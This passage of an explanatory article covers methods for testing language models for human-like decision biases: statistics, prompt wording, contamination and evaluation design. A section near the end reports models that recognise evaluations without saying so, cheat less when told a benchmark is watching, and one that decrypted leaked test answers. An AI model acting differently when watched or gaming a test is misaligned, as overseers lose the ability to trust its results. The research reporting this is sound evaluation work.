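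Models that reasoned also did better on tests of four axioms of rational choice. For instance, they more often chose the same option when the researchers swapped the order of the options. In some of these tests, the researchers told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so the results partly measured whether it could follow that instruction. They gave no such instruction for the choices between guaranteed amounts and gambles, and the models still followed expected value.

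Other oddities remained even with reasoning. People usually demand more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it (the endowment effect). Qwen3-4B did the opposite, setting an average selling price of $5.17 for items it would buy for $7.89. Most of the models also strongly preferred a gamble with known 50/50 odds to one with the same prize and unknown odds.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 Americans choices based on three pairs of gambles, varying the order, the framing as gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain itself. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were almost unaffected by order and largely unaffected by framing, and their choices closely matched those of an agent that maximises expected value (correlations of 0.86 to 1). The other group, which the researchers call conversational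 models, responded strongly to both. People were less affected by framing than the conversational models were.

Ge and colleagues compared related open models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it trained for mathematics, and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning probably explains the difference between the groups. Writing more is apparently not enough, because conversational models often made choices further from expected value when asked for a mathematical explanation than when asked for a single sentence.

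Three pairs of gambles are a narrow basis for a general claim, particularly as the researchers picked pairs on which people tend to depart from expected value. But Kraishan also tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Framing hardly affected these models' choices between gambles, yet it greatly changed their answers to Kraishan's business scenarios. Unless the scoring is at fault, this suggests that the task accounts for an important part of the difference.

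### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A preference between two gambles shouldn't depend on whether people are asked to choose between them or price them. In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people's preferences often do. In an invented example, one gamble offers an 80% chance of $10 and the other a 25% chance of $32, so both have an expected value of $8. Given a pair like this, many people choose the safer gamble but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. One explanation is that people focus on the probability of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they set a price.

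A preregistered experiment looked for the same reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings. It used 28 pairs of this kind and asked for the choice and the two prices in separate conversations. If *c* is the share of runs in which a model chooses the safer gamble, and *v* is the probability that the safer gamble gets the higher price, the rate of inconsistency is

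*c*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *c*)*v*.

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, and its choices and prices are independent, the two will favour different gambles 59% of the time (0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.59).

In the main version of the experiment, the average mismatch rate fell from 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings to 30.7% at the highest. The rate at the lowest settings is close to the 50% that coin tosses would give, but coin tosses would produce both kinds of mismatch equally often. At those settings, the models chose the safer gamble and priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of comparisons, and did the opposite in only 9.5%. At the highest settings, these figures were 25.4% and 5.3%.

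Part of the improvement may come from answers varying less between runs. Whenever *c* and *v* differ, some disagreement remains even if each choice is matched with the prices in the most favourable way. This minimum fell from 34.2% to 27.1%, so about 7 points of the improvement came from closer agreement between choices and prices. The other 10 or 11 points could come from the reduced variation.

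All four models became more consistent at the higher setting, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least. In separate pairs where one gamble was plainly better, the models were rarely inconsistent.

### How the results could fit together

Reasoning may help most when a calculation can settle the choice. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives an example in which two people each spend nine hours on home maintenance, spread over three tasks. Models tend to answer "more" when asked whether one person spends more time than the other, and "less" when asked whether that person spends less. A model that adds up the hours gets equal totals however the question is worded. Gambles are similar, because the expected value is the same in the gain and loss versions and in either order.

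Many of Kraishan's scenarios have no such calculation. No formula gives the right share of a marketing budget, for example, so the model has no fixed result to reach, and an arbitrary number in the prompt can still influence its answer however long it reasons.

Reasoning may also give a persuasive cue more influence, because the model can use the cue as a reason for its choice. A satisfaction label is an easily stated reason for choosing a product, whereas the fact that a product is already in the basket is a poor one. Tak and colleagues similarly found that telling models to act as if they felt an emotion changed decisions more reliably in models that reasoned. A reasoning Qwen3 model told to be afraid almost never gambled. This is weaker evidence than the label result, since the prompt asked the models to act out the emotion.

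No experiment has tested this interpretation directly, and some results fit it poorly. Pricing each gamble at its expected value and choosing the one with the higher value would remove nearly all the reversals, yet at the highest settings the models were still inconsistent in almost a third of comparisons. The studies also differ in their models, amounts of reasoning and scoring, any of which could explain part of the contrast. Kraishan's models averaged at most about 1,600 reasoning tokens, so much longer traces might have helped.

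A direct test could run the same models in one web shop, with reasoning off or high, and record the number of tokens they generate. Half of the users would state a goal that makes one product the right answer, such as the lowest price per kilogram, and half would state no goal. Within each group, the shop would do one of four things: add nothing, preselect a product by an announced coin toss, show a genuine satisfaction label, or show the same label with a notice that the shop had assigned it at random. The genuine label should be weak enough that agents without reasoning follow it only about 70% of the time, so that the rate can rise with reasoning.

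If the interpretation is right, reasoning should reduce the influence of every cue when the user has stated a goal. When the user has not stated one, reasoning should increase the influence of only the genuine label. If it also increased the influence of the random label, the models would be responding to how persuasive the label sounds, even when they know it carries no information.

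## How can an effect be told apart from noise and from the wording of one prompt?

Even with 12,350 calls, Kraishan couldn't establish whether most of the reversed biases were reliable, because each bias had only five scenarios. More calls on the same scenarios would hardly have helped, since the thousandth answer from a language model usually adds much less information than the thousandth participant in a human experiment.

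### Why a thousand calls are not a thousand participants

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that separate calls with the same prompt may be independent draws from one model's possible answers, but they aren't independent in the way that different people's answers are. People differ in their tastes and experience, whereas repeated calls all go to a model with the same training.

In the earlier hotel example, 200 calls per condition give a fair estimate of how preselection affects the travel assistant on that one page. They provide very little evidence about how the assistant would treat other pairs of hotels, so the company needs to test more pairs if it wants to know that.

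The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the answers to the same scenario are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different scenarios, and 1 if each scenario always gets the same answer. With *n* calls per scenario, the design effect is

DE = 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of calls by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would estimate the average equally well. Suppose a study has 5 scenarios, 200 calls for each, and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between answers to the same scenario. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5, so the 1,000 calls provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. A standard error that ignores this is about ten times too small. More calls to the same scenarios would add almost no information, because each scenario can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent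 answers, which is two here.

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each benchmark item ten times. The correlation between judgements of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt, so ten judgements gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

The formula needs care when an experiment runs both the control and the treatment on every scenario. Differences in how attractive the options are then cancel out, and the variation that matters is how much the effect differs between scenarios. Suppose the effect of preselection varies between pairs of hotels with a hypothetical standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 5 pairs and 200 calls per condition for each pair, the standard error of the average effect is about 7 points. Spreading the same number of calls over 50 pairs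 reduces it to about 3 points. Making ten times as many calls on the original 5 pairs would leave it close to 7.

The number of scenarios is a better guide than the number of calls to how far a result generalises. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) analysed more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models, but its prompts came from 220 scenarios covering eight biases, or about 27 per bias. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning a study's size by the number of independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions.

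The 59 model versions that Satla and Nagaraj tested are also clustered, in 17 broad groups of related releases, so a simple average gives more weight to developers with many releases. They therefore also averaged by group. This made little difference for choices between bare labels, where the average distance from an even split was 0.327 by version and 0.322 by group.

### Variation between wordings

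Physicists distinguish statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from the design of the experiment and doesn't shrink with more data. Seryakov, a former CERN physicist, argues that AI researchers often overlook systematic uncertainty. Prompt wording is one source of it, because repeating the same prompt repeats any effect of its wording.

*Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* gives an example in which GPT could judge whichever set was named "Set B" to be closer to "Set A" in at least 80% of cases. It argues that no prompt is neutral, and that researchers should borrow methods from experiments on people instead of searching for a perfect prompt.

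Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, works out how much each source of variation adds to the uncertainty of an average score. In simplified form,

variance of the average = σ²(items)/*N* + σ²(wordings)/*V* + σ²(repeats)/(*N* × *V* × *R*),

where *N* is the number of items, *V* the number of wordings and *R* the number of times each prompt is repeated. Adding items or repeats leaves the middle term unchanged, and only more wordings can reduce it. The full formula has similar terms for the choice of model judge. In Messing's safety and ideology tests, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less and less often as the data grew, because they narrowed around an estimate that still depended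 on these choices.

Wording isn't always an important source of error, though. In Messing's safety test, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and wording on its own for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study to find the sources of variation. Both tests involve judgements with fairly clear criteria, so they are weak evidence that wording matters as little when a model chooses between two similar hotels.

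### Why two tests of the same effect can disagree

Pagliaro's Bias Strength Index study, *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2026), tested eleven biases in eight models with paired control and treatment prompts and separated sampling error from the variation between prompt wordings, according to Bose's *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026). The variation between wordings was larger for most biases. Many non-negligible effects failed a conservative test that compared wordings but were significant in a mixed-effects analysis of the individual trials.

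Suppose a researcher writes five versions of a framing problem and sends each version to a model 200 times per condition. The shifts are 30, 25, 10, 2 and −7 percentage points, for an average of 12.

- A test at the level of wordings treats the five shifts as five data points. They differ so much that the standard error is about 7 points and the 95% interval runs from −7 to 31. The effect isn't significant.
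- A test at the level of trials uses all 2,000 answers. If it assumes that the true shift is the same under every wording, the standard error is only about 2 points and the interval runs from about 8 to 16. The effect is clearly significant.

A mixed-effects model accounts for groups in the data, such as answers to the same wording, and its result depends on what the researcher allows to vary between groups. The result resembles that of the second test if only the starting level can vary, and that of the first test if the size of the effect can vary too.

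The trial-level test checks whether the treatment changed answers to these five prompts, while the wording-level test checks whether it would probably do the same with a sixth. With only five wordings, the wording-level test has little power, so a non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is absent. The effects on which Pagliaro's tests disagreed are probably real for the prompts tested, but the data don't establish that they extend to others.

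*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) uses a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data, to calculate one interval that covers variation across tasks, wordings and responses. The bootstrap first resamples the tasks, then the wordings within each task, and then the responses to each wording. Resampling only the responses would treat the chosen tasks and wordings as the only ones of interest.

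### Sending the same prompt twice

A model's answer can also change for no visible reason. Lukassen and colleagues dealt with this by sending their judges an unchanged prompt a second time, and Satla and Nagaraj used the same control on questions with correct answers. They took 60 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a public collection of reasoning tasks, and gave them to 41 model versions in four forms:

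1. the original prompt;
2. the same prompt with each option's label moved forward by one place;
3. the same prompt with the last option moved to the front;
4. an exact repeat of the original.

They compared the content of the answers, so a model that still chose the same date after its letter changed from A to B counted as consistent. They then subtracted the share of answers that changed on the exact repeat. The table gives this excess in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

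| Model versions | Relabelled | Reordered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 18, temperature 0 | 6.7 (4.6 to 8.8) | 8.2 (5.7 to 10.7) |
| Another 10, temperature 0 | 11.8 (7.2 to 17.2) | 16.6 (11.8 to 21.4) |
| 13 with no temperature set | 0.7 (0.0 to 1.5) | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.2) |

Relabelling and reordering clearly changed answers in the first two groups but hardly changed them in the third. The groups contain different models, so the comparison can't show whether the temperature setting matters. The 13 versions may just be better at these questions. Satla and Nagaraj also tried only one relabelling and one reordering, and other arrangements could have larger or smaller effects.

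The exact repeat was necessary even at a temperature of 0, which should remove randomness. On the 50 questions with objective answers, the second group of models changed 26 of 500 answers when given the same prompt again. Messing cites research in which the computing infrastructure alone made accuracy vary at temperature 0, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

Accuracy can stay the same even when answers change. GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 on the objective questions both before and after relabelling, but 11 of its answers had changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. On the exact repeat, only four answers changed. Satla and Nagaraj chose this case as an illustration after seeing the results, and with 50 questions, the difference between 11 and 4 could be partly luck. Their larger samples show the same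 problem. When they reordered the options for the second group of models, 113 of 500 answers changed, but accuracy rose by only three points because 33 answers went from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right.

### Models with no room to move

A model that always gives the same answer may look robust when it only has a strong preference on that question. If it already picks one hotel every time, preselecting that hotel can't raise its share above 100%. This ceiling effect also limited the net influence of defaults in the study by Montero-Porras and colleagues.

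In the hotel example, preselecting hotel B raised its share from 42% to 59%, which roughly doubled the odds. Suppose hotel B had been so cheap that the model chose it with probability 0.99 even without preselection. Doubling the odds would raise this to 0.995. In 200 runs per condition, the experimenter would expect the model to choose hotel B 198 times without preselection and 199 times with it, and would find no effect.

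Token probabilities can show the shift. Preselection adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), in both cases. Reading probabilities is especially useful for tests at temperature 0 because, as Messing notes, those tests don't show how spread out the probabilities are.

Some developers don't expose these probabilities, but graded scales can serve a similar purpose. In another experiment, Satla and Nagaraj showed models a proposed answer and told them that either they or another model had written it. All 34 versions that qualified for the comparison at a temperature of 0.7 corrected wrong answers every time, regardless of the stated author. In a separate task, 40 versions rated the reliability of answers from 1 to 7, and the same text scored 0.10 points higher on average when the prompt attributed it to the model doing the rating (95% interval 0.06 to 0.16).

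The rating revealed a preference that the corrections couldn't, but this doesn't show that the preference affects decisions. On the 60 public questions, where models did make mistakes, the first 18 versions corrected wrong answers about equally often under both attributions (a difference of 0.1 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 1.5). A graded scale can detect a shift too small to change any choice, so a good study reports both measures.

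A model can also look robust because it almost always fails. Satla and Nagaraj had models navigate maps to a goal, with or without misleading directions. With the whole map visible, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the goal in 9 of 192 attempts without the directions and 11 of 192 with them. More than 180 attempts in each condition ended because the reply ran past the length limit, so the similar scores don't show that the model resisted the directions.

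Sometimes another part of the prompt determines the model's answer so strongly that the effect being tested cannot appear. Bose tested whether gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, would agree to a costly request more often after another agent had done it a favour. The model agreed every time when the prompt described it as warm and cooperative, and refused almost every time when the prompt described it as sceptical and independent. The favour could make no difference under either description.

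One remedy is to make the two hotels closer to equally attractive. The hotel experimenter could raise hotel B's price in steps until the model chose it about half the time, then preselect hotel B and find the new price at which this happened. The difference between the two prices would express the effect in euros. The test would also let the company tell close decisions, where preselection matters, from bookings with a clear winner, where the company can ignore it.

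A lack of variation can exaggerate effects as well as hide them. Models' answers usually vary less than people's, which inflates Cohen's *d* because the standard deviation is its denominator. In the experiment by Suri and colleagues, GPT-3.5's ratings of the medicine didn't vary at all within either wording, so *d* has no finite value, even though the shift between wordings was similar in size to the human one. Differences in the original units are therefore a better way to compare models with people.

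### Missing answers and repeated tests

Refusal rates can differ widely between conditions. In another of Bose's experiments, gpt-oss-120B divided points between members of two groups, and its refusal rate ranged from 0% to 23.8%. The software at first recorded these refusals as formatting errors because it didn't recognise their curly apostrophes. Bose considers the refusals the main finding. The favouritism in the remaining answers is hard to interpret because refusals removed a different share of answers from each condition.

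A researcher can check how much missing answers could matter by assuming the worst about them. In the map experiment, misleading directions reduced Command A's success rate by 18.8 points when the whole map was visible. When Satla and Nagaraj let every invalid or unclear attempt count as either a success or a failure, the reduction stayed between 15.1 and 29.2 points, so missing answers can't account for the harm.

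Running many tests also raises the chance of a false positive. Wang and colleagues ran 112 tests of whether assigned personas, such as an occupation, affected the consistency of models' budget choices. Even if personas had no effect, between five and six of these tests would be significant at the 5% level on average. After correcting for the number of tests, Wang and colleagues found no significant effects.

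A researcher who applies a correction still has to decide which tests it should cover. Satla and Nagaraj's Cohere ranking test, which only just qualified as uneven, had an adjusted value of 0.037 when the correction covered only tests with enough usable replies. With the same replies, the value was 0.054, above the threshold, when the correction covered every planned test.

The choice of model and prompt leaves even more room for error. Messing cites a re-evaluation of studies that used models to label data, which showed that a researcher could reverse the direction of 68% of the significant effects by deliberately choosing the configuration. Preregistration limits this freedom because researchers publish their prompts, settings and planned analysis before collecting data.

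### Controls to look for

Few studies have all of these controls, and some claims don't need them all. For example, a company that tests its only booking page doesn't need 50 scenarios.

| Control | Error it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| Many scenarios, with intervals calculated across scenarios | Treating repeated calls as independent evidence |
| Several wordings of each prompt | Taking a quirk of one wording for a general effect |
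| An exact repeat of the original prompt | Counting random changes as effects of the manipulation |
| Counterbalanced labels and positions, in a crossed design | Confusing a preference for a name or place with a preference for the option |
| An unrelated sentence in the control prompt when the treatment adds text | Crediting a cue with the effect of any added text |
| Averages by model family as well as by version | Letting one developer's releases dominate the result |
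| Choice shares for each condition, with some near 50% | Mistaking a ceiling or floor for robustness |
| Token probabilities or a graded scale alongside choices | Missing a shift too small to change the choice |
| Counts of answers that changed, not only accuracy | Missing gains and losses that cancel out |
| Effects in the original units | Exaggerating effects because a model's answers hardly vary |
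| Invalid answers and refusals for each condition, with worst-case bounds | Comparing groups that lost different kinds of answers |
| A preregistered analysis, corrected for the number of tests | Reporting the few results that chance or a convenient prompt made significant |

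## Is the model choosing, or repeating a famous experiment?

The controls for noise and wording can show that a shift is real, but not what causes it. Language models train on textbooks, papers and blog posts that describe the classic experiments and their results, so a model that shows one of the classic effects may have learned it from those descriptions.

Solomon Asch's conformity experiment is a good example. A participant says which of three lines matches a reference line, which is easy. But first, several other people secretly working with the experimenter all give the same wrong answer aloud. Participants went along with the group in about 37% of these trials. If a model also gives the wrong answer after reading other agents' answers, there are at least four possible explanations:

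- General tendency: the model gives weight to what others say, in this task and elsewhere.
- Recall: the model reproduces published results from its training data. This is contamination.
- Playing the part: the model recognises the experiment and answers as a participant is expected to.
- Obedience to words: the prompt mentions "conformity", and the model treats the word as an instruction.

A general tendency would probably also affect a travel assistant that reads hotel reviews. The other three might disappear once the task no longer looked like the experiment.

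### Naming the experiment and changing the story

Bose built PsyAgentBench, a set of experiments, to separate these explanations. The experiments vary the prompt and the task independently. The prompt either names the experiment, for instance by telling the model it is taking part in a replication of Asch's study, or presents the same task as routine work. The task is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. For example, strings of made-up symbols replace Asch's lines, and a fictional logistics failure replaces the disease problem.

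Bose ran each of the four combinations without a persona, with a one-sentence description of an agreeable character, and with one of a sceptical character. Each condition produced between 120 and 160 usable answers. The conformity test covered three open models, but the other tests used only gpt-oss-120B. The table shows that model's results without a persona:

| | People | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented |
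| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% |
| Anchoring index | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Framing effect (points) | 50 | 2 | 2 | 62 | 79 |
| Sunk cost effect (points) | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The anchoring index is 0 if a suggested number has no effect on the estimate and about 1 if the estimate follows it. The framing effect is how much more often the model chose the certain option when the prompt described gains instead of losses. The sunk cost effect is how much more often the model continued a project when the prompt mentioned earlier spending.

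The model conformed only when the prompt named the experiment, which is evidence against a general tendency to conform on easy questions. In those cases it would state the correct answer and then write that it was following the group, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. But a prompt that mentions a conformity experiment also suggests what to do, so the result doesn't show whether the model was acting out a study it recognised or taking the word "conformity" as an instruction. Bose proposes giving the task a false label. If a model still conformed after being told that the line task was a study of anchoring, the word "conformity" couldn't be the cause.

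The two Llama models almost never conformed without a persona, even when the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt named the experiment and included the agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with Asch's lines but only 3.8% with the invented symbols, as one would expect if the effect depended on recalling the original experiment. In gpt-oss-120B, switching from lines to symbols reduced conformity only from 96.7% to 85.8%, which Bose reads as a sign of a more general mechanism. Without a persona, however, the switch reduced its conformity by more than half, so the familiar material mattered for this model too. The two versions of the task also weren't equally hard for the Llama models, which got up to 10% of the symbol questions wrong even without seeing other agents' answers.

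Naming the experiment hardly affected anchoring, which depended on whether the model knew the answer. The suggested number had no effect on general-knowledge questions, while on invented quantities the model more or less repeated it. If the model were simply recalling the published result, it would show some anchoring on the textbook questions. But the invented questions are a poor test of contamination because they remove the model's knowledge along with the familiar material. When a prompt asks about a made-up commodity and contains only one number, using that number is arguably reasonable. People also anchor on things they partly know, and Bose didn't test such questions.

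The model showed no sunk cost effect under any condition, so naming a famous experiment isn't always enough to make it reproduce the result. However, the prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective. This made the answer so clear that a modest effect of past spending might not have shown up.

### An effect that grows on new material

Without a label, the model nearly always chose the certain option in the framing test, whichever wording it saw, which left little room for a framing effect. Under the sceptical persona, it chose the certain option about half the time, but the framing effect without a label was still only 4 points on the textbook version and −14 on the invented one. So a strong preference for the certain option probably isn't the only reason for the missing effect, although the persona may have changed more than that preference.

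When the prompt named the experiment, the effect was 62 points on the textbook disease problem and 79 on the invented logistics failure. This counts against simple recall of the textbook figures. A model that had memorised the results of the disease problem should reproduce them most faithfully on that problem. The logistics failure has no published figures, so if the model were relying on recall, the effect should have shrunk there, as Llama 3.3 70B's conformity did.

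But a model can know the general pattern without recalling any figures, so using new material doesn't rule out this knowledge. A psychology student who has learned that people play it safe with gains and gamble with losses could act out the pattern in any new story, perhaps more freely with no remembered answer to match. The increase from 62 to 79 points also comes from a single pair of scenarios, so some other difference between the two stories could explain it.

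Broader comparisons suggest that a study's fame doesn't guarantee that models will reproduce its results. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 foundational studies, deliberately chosen for their classic, well-replicated effects, and ran them on ten models. The models' agreement with people was limited and inconsistent. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments. On the text experiments, the best model's average answers explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 93% when one half of the human data was used to predict the other. The *CogGym* result is weaker evidence against contamination, because a model could have learned a paper's headline result without learning how people answered each question.

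### What one sentence of personality does

The agreeable character in PsyAgentBench "values group harmony highly", while the sceptical one is "comfortable disagreeing with others". If these descriptions made the model more or less suggestible in general, each should move all the effects in the same direction.

The sceptical persona eliminated conformity in all three models but reduced anchoring on invented quantities only slightly. In the named framing test, it reversed the effect, which went from 62 points to −32 on the textbook version and from 79 to −46 on the invented one.

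In the conformity results, the model may simply have been following instructions, since "comfortable disagreeing with others" is close to telling it not to conform. Bose therefore treats the results as effects of these particular sentences, not of personality. The reversed framing effect is harder to explain this way, because the sentence doesn't mention gambling. The effect was much stronger when the prompt named the experiment, so the model may have been playing a participant who defies the expected result, but the experiment can't confirm this.

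Personas made no clear difference in Wang and colleagues' budget tests. But an occupation doesn't tell a model how consistent to be, while Bose's sentences come close to describing the behaviour being tested.

Some researchers use personas to simulate people. Liu and colleagues tried four ways of setting up an agent, varying details such as its background and role, and found that some matched people's results much better than others. Adding more detail did not reliably help. If a researcher tries personas until one reproduces a published effect, the match is weak evidence that the same persona will predict an unpublished effect.

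A prompt can also contain advice without assigning a character. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to control for this by putting guidance of the same form in both conditions. The guidance in one was that items listed first "may deserve closer consideration", and in the other that order "does not reliably indicate option quality". Both prompts therefore contain guidance, but the advice is opposite, so a model that simply follows it would appear biased in one condition and unbiased in the other.

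### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Bose's named prompts create it deliberately, but recent models often suspect a test without being told. The UK AI Security Institute found in its tests that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so the rate could be lower for an ordinary choice between hotels. A model that considers the possibility also may not conclude that it is being tested.

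Like Claude, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them, Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Researchers can't count on a model to mention this. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Removing the answers that mention a test would therefore miss most of the cases in which the model recognised one.

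This awareness matters for an experiment if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 includes little about this. A judge model linked the awareness to a concrete choice or action in 43% of audit transcripts, but that figure doesn't show which way the choice moved or by how much.

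Two experiments that varied the prompt provide more direct evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. When a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from one unusual task.

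*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, examined how agents handle warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Stating only that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the purpose of the evaluation shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may help explain the apparent disagreement with peralice's result, since peralice's added line also mentioned what the benchmark measured.

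Together with PsyAgentBench, these results suggest that what a model thinks a test is about can matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. This is a serious problem for choice experiments, which are often presented to the model as experiments. Even when they aren't, two bare options and a famous story about 600 lives reveal the purpose.

A model that guesses the experiment's purpose may produce the textbook bias if it treats the task as playing a human participant, but it may avoid the bias or overcorrect if it treats the task as reasoning well. Overcorrection might explain the reversed biases that Kraishan found, but nobody has tested this.

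Naming the experiment in both conditions doesn't cancel the effect of naming it. Bose named it in both the gain and loss versions, and the difference between them rose from 2 points to 62. Subtracting one condition from the other removes only influences that affect both equally, and telling a model that it is in a framing experiment can affect its answers to the two versions differently.

### Refusals as missing data

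Bose's remaining test is the one on group favouritism, in which gpt-oss-120B sometimes refused to divide the points. In the original experiments, people assigned to groups on trivial grounds gave more to members of their own group. The textbook version for the model uses supposed preferences for the painters Klee and Kandinsky, and the invented version uses nonsense group names assigned by a coin toss. The score is

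(points to own group − points to other group) / total points.

In people this is about 0.35. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B scored between 0.215 and 0.248 on the textbook version and between 0.134 and 0.146 on the invented one, either without a persona or with the agreeable one. With the sceptical persona it scored about 0.08. These scores exclude the refusals, which varied with both the label and the persona:

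| Refusal rate | Agreeable persona | No persona | Sceptical persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unnamed, textbook | 0.0% | 14.4% | 3.1% |
| Named, textbook | 2.5% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Unnamed, invented | 1.9% | 19.4% | 4.4% |
| Named, invented | 3.8% | 10.0% | 3.8% |

Without a persona, naming the experiment increased refusals for the Klee and Kandinsky groups and reduced them for the fictional ones. Bose suggests that, with the fictional groups, the name makes it clearer that the task is a harmless exercise and not real discrimination.

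The missing answers could change the conclusion. In the named textbook condition without a persona, 76.2% of trials have a score. The overall average would be about 0.4 if the model had given all the points to its own group in every refused trial, and slightly below zero if it had given them all to the other group. Under the agreeable persona, only 2.5% of trials are missing, and the same calculation changes the average by at most about 0.03. The favouritism score is therefore fairly secure under the agreeable persona but close to uninformative without a persona.

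Those extremes are unlikely, but refusals probably aren't random either. A model may refuse most often where it would otherwise show the strongest favouritism. Huang and colleagues similarly found almost no stereotyping in three older models on questions about ambiguous social situations, but the models often refused to answer. The correct answer to those questions was "cannot be determined", so a model that declines out of caution can look much like one that has judged the evidence insufficient.

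Rewriting a prompt until the model stops refusing may not help, because the new wording can also change the model's choice. In Bose's test, adding a persona reduced refusals, but the sceptical persona also reduced favouritism.

### New scenarios, hidden purposes and realistic tasks

Writing new scenarios is the easiest defence against recall, and it showed how much Llama 3.3 70B's conformity depended on familiar material. But people outside the developer usually can't check that a scenario, or something close to it, is absent from the training data. The new version may also be harder or give the model less information, as with Bose's invented quantities. Testing each effect with several new scenarios would at least show whether the result depends on one of them.

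Another approach is to test whether the model can recall the published result. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers gave an agent a paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and asked it for the expected effect size. They flagged a study as possibly contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 of the published Cohen's *d*. This check can catch recall of an exact result, but it would also flag a good guess. It may also miss a model that gets the number wrong but has learned the general finding, for example that people choose more cautiously when options are described as gains.

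A model is less likely to act like a subject in an experiment if the experimenter hides the purpose of the test. The experimenter can remove words such as "bias" and "experiment" and present the choice as ordinary work, but the model may still recognise the test without mentioning it.

*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) argues for the opposite approach, in which the prompt makes the experimental design unambiguous. It recommends stating what the experimenter is randomising and from which range of values. If a prompt raises a hotel's price from €120 to €200, for example, the model may infer that the hotel is better or that it is high season, and the experiment then measures more than the effect of price. Stating that the price was drawn at random between €100 and €200 removes the reason for either inference.

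But the same statement reveals that the study is about price. PsyAgentBench shows how much damage revealing the purpose can do, at least in one model. In a price experiment, the researcher could describe the random draw without mentioning the expected result. This compromise works less well for framing, where explaining that the wording was chosen at random would reveal the manipulation. Running the experiment with and without the disclosure would show whether it matters.

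Realistic tasks avoid some of these problems because they resemble normal use. For safety tests, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts from real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and simulates how a new model would continue them. A travel company could similarly take past bookings and change only which hotel the page preselected.

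Suitable material is hard to get. OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not reveal the same failures, or the same failure rates, as current private ones, because people now use AI differently. Few outside researchers have recent private conversations. Real bookings also differ in many ways at once, and there is rarely a human baseline for exactly the same choices.

Realistic agents can also encounter contamination during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to a web-search test had leaked online in papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A shopping agent with web access could likewise find a paper describing the shop used in its test, so the experimenter has to restrict its searches or check its browsing history afterwards.

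## If a model's choices shift as people's do, is the cause the same?

Ruling out recall of known experiments doesn't settle whether the cause is the same, because very different processes can produce the same choices. A pocket calculator and a child counting on their fingers both find that 2 + 3 is 5. The neuroscientist David Marr separated the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses to solve it. Behaviour alone often can't show which procedure a system used.

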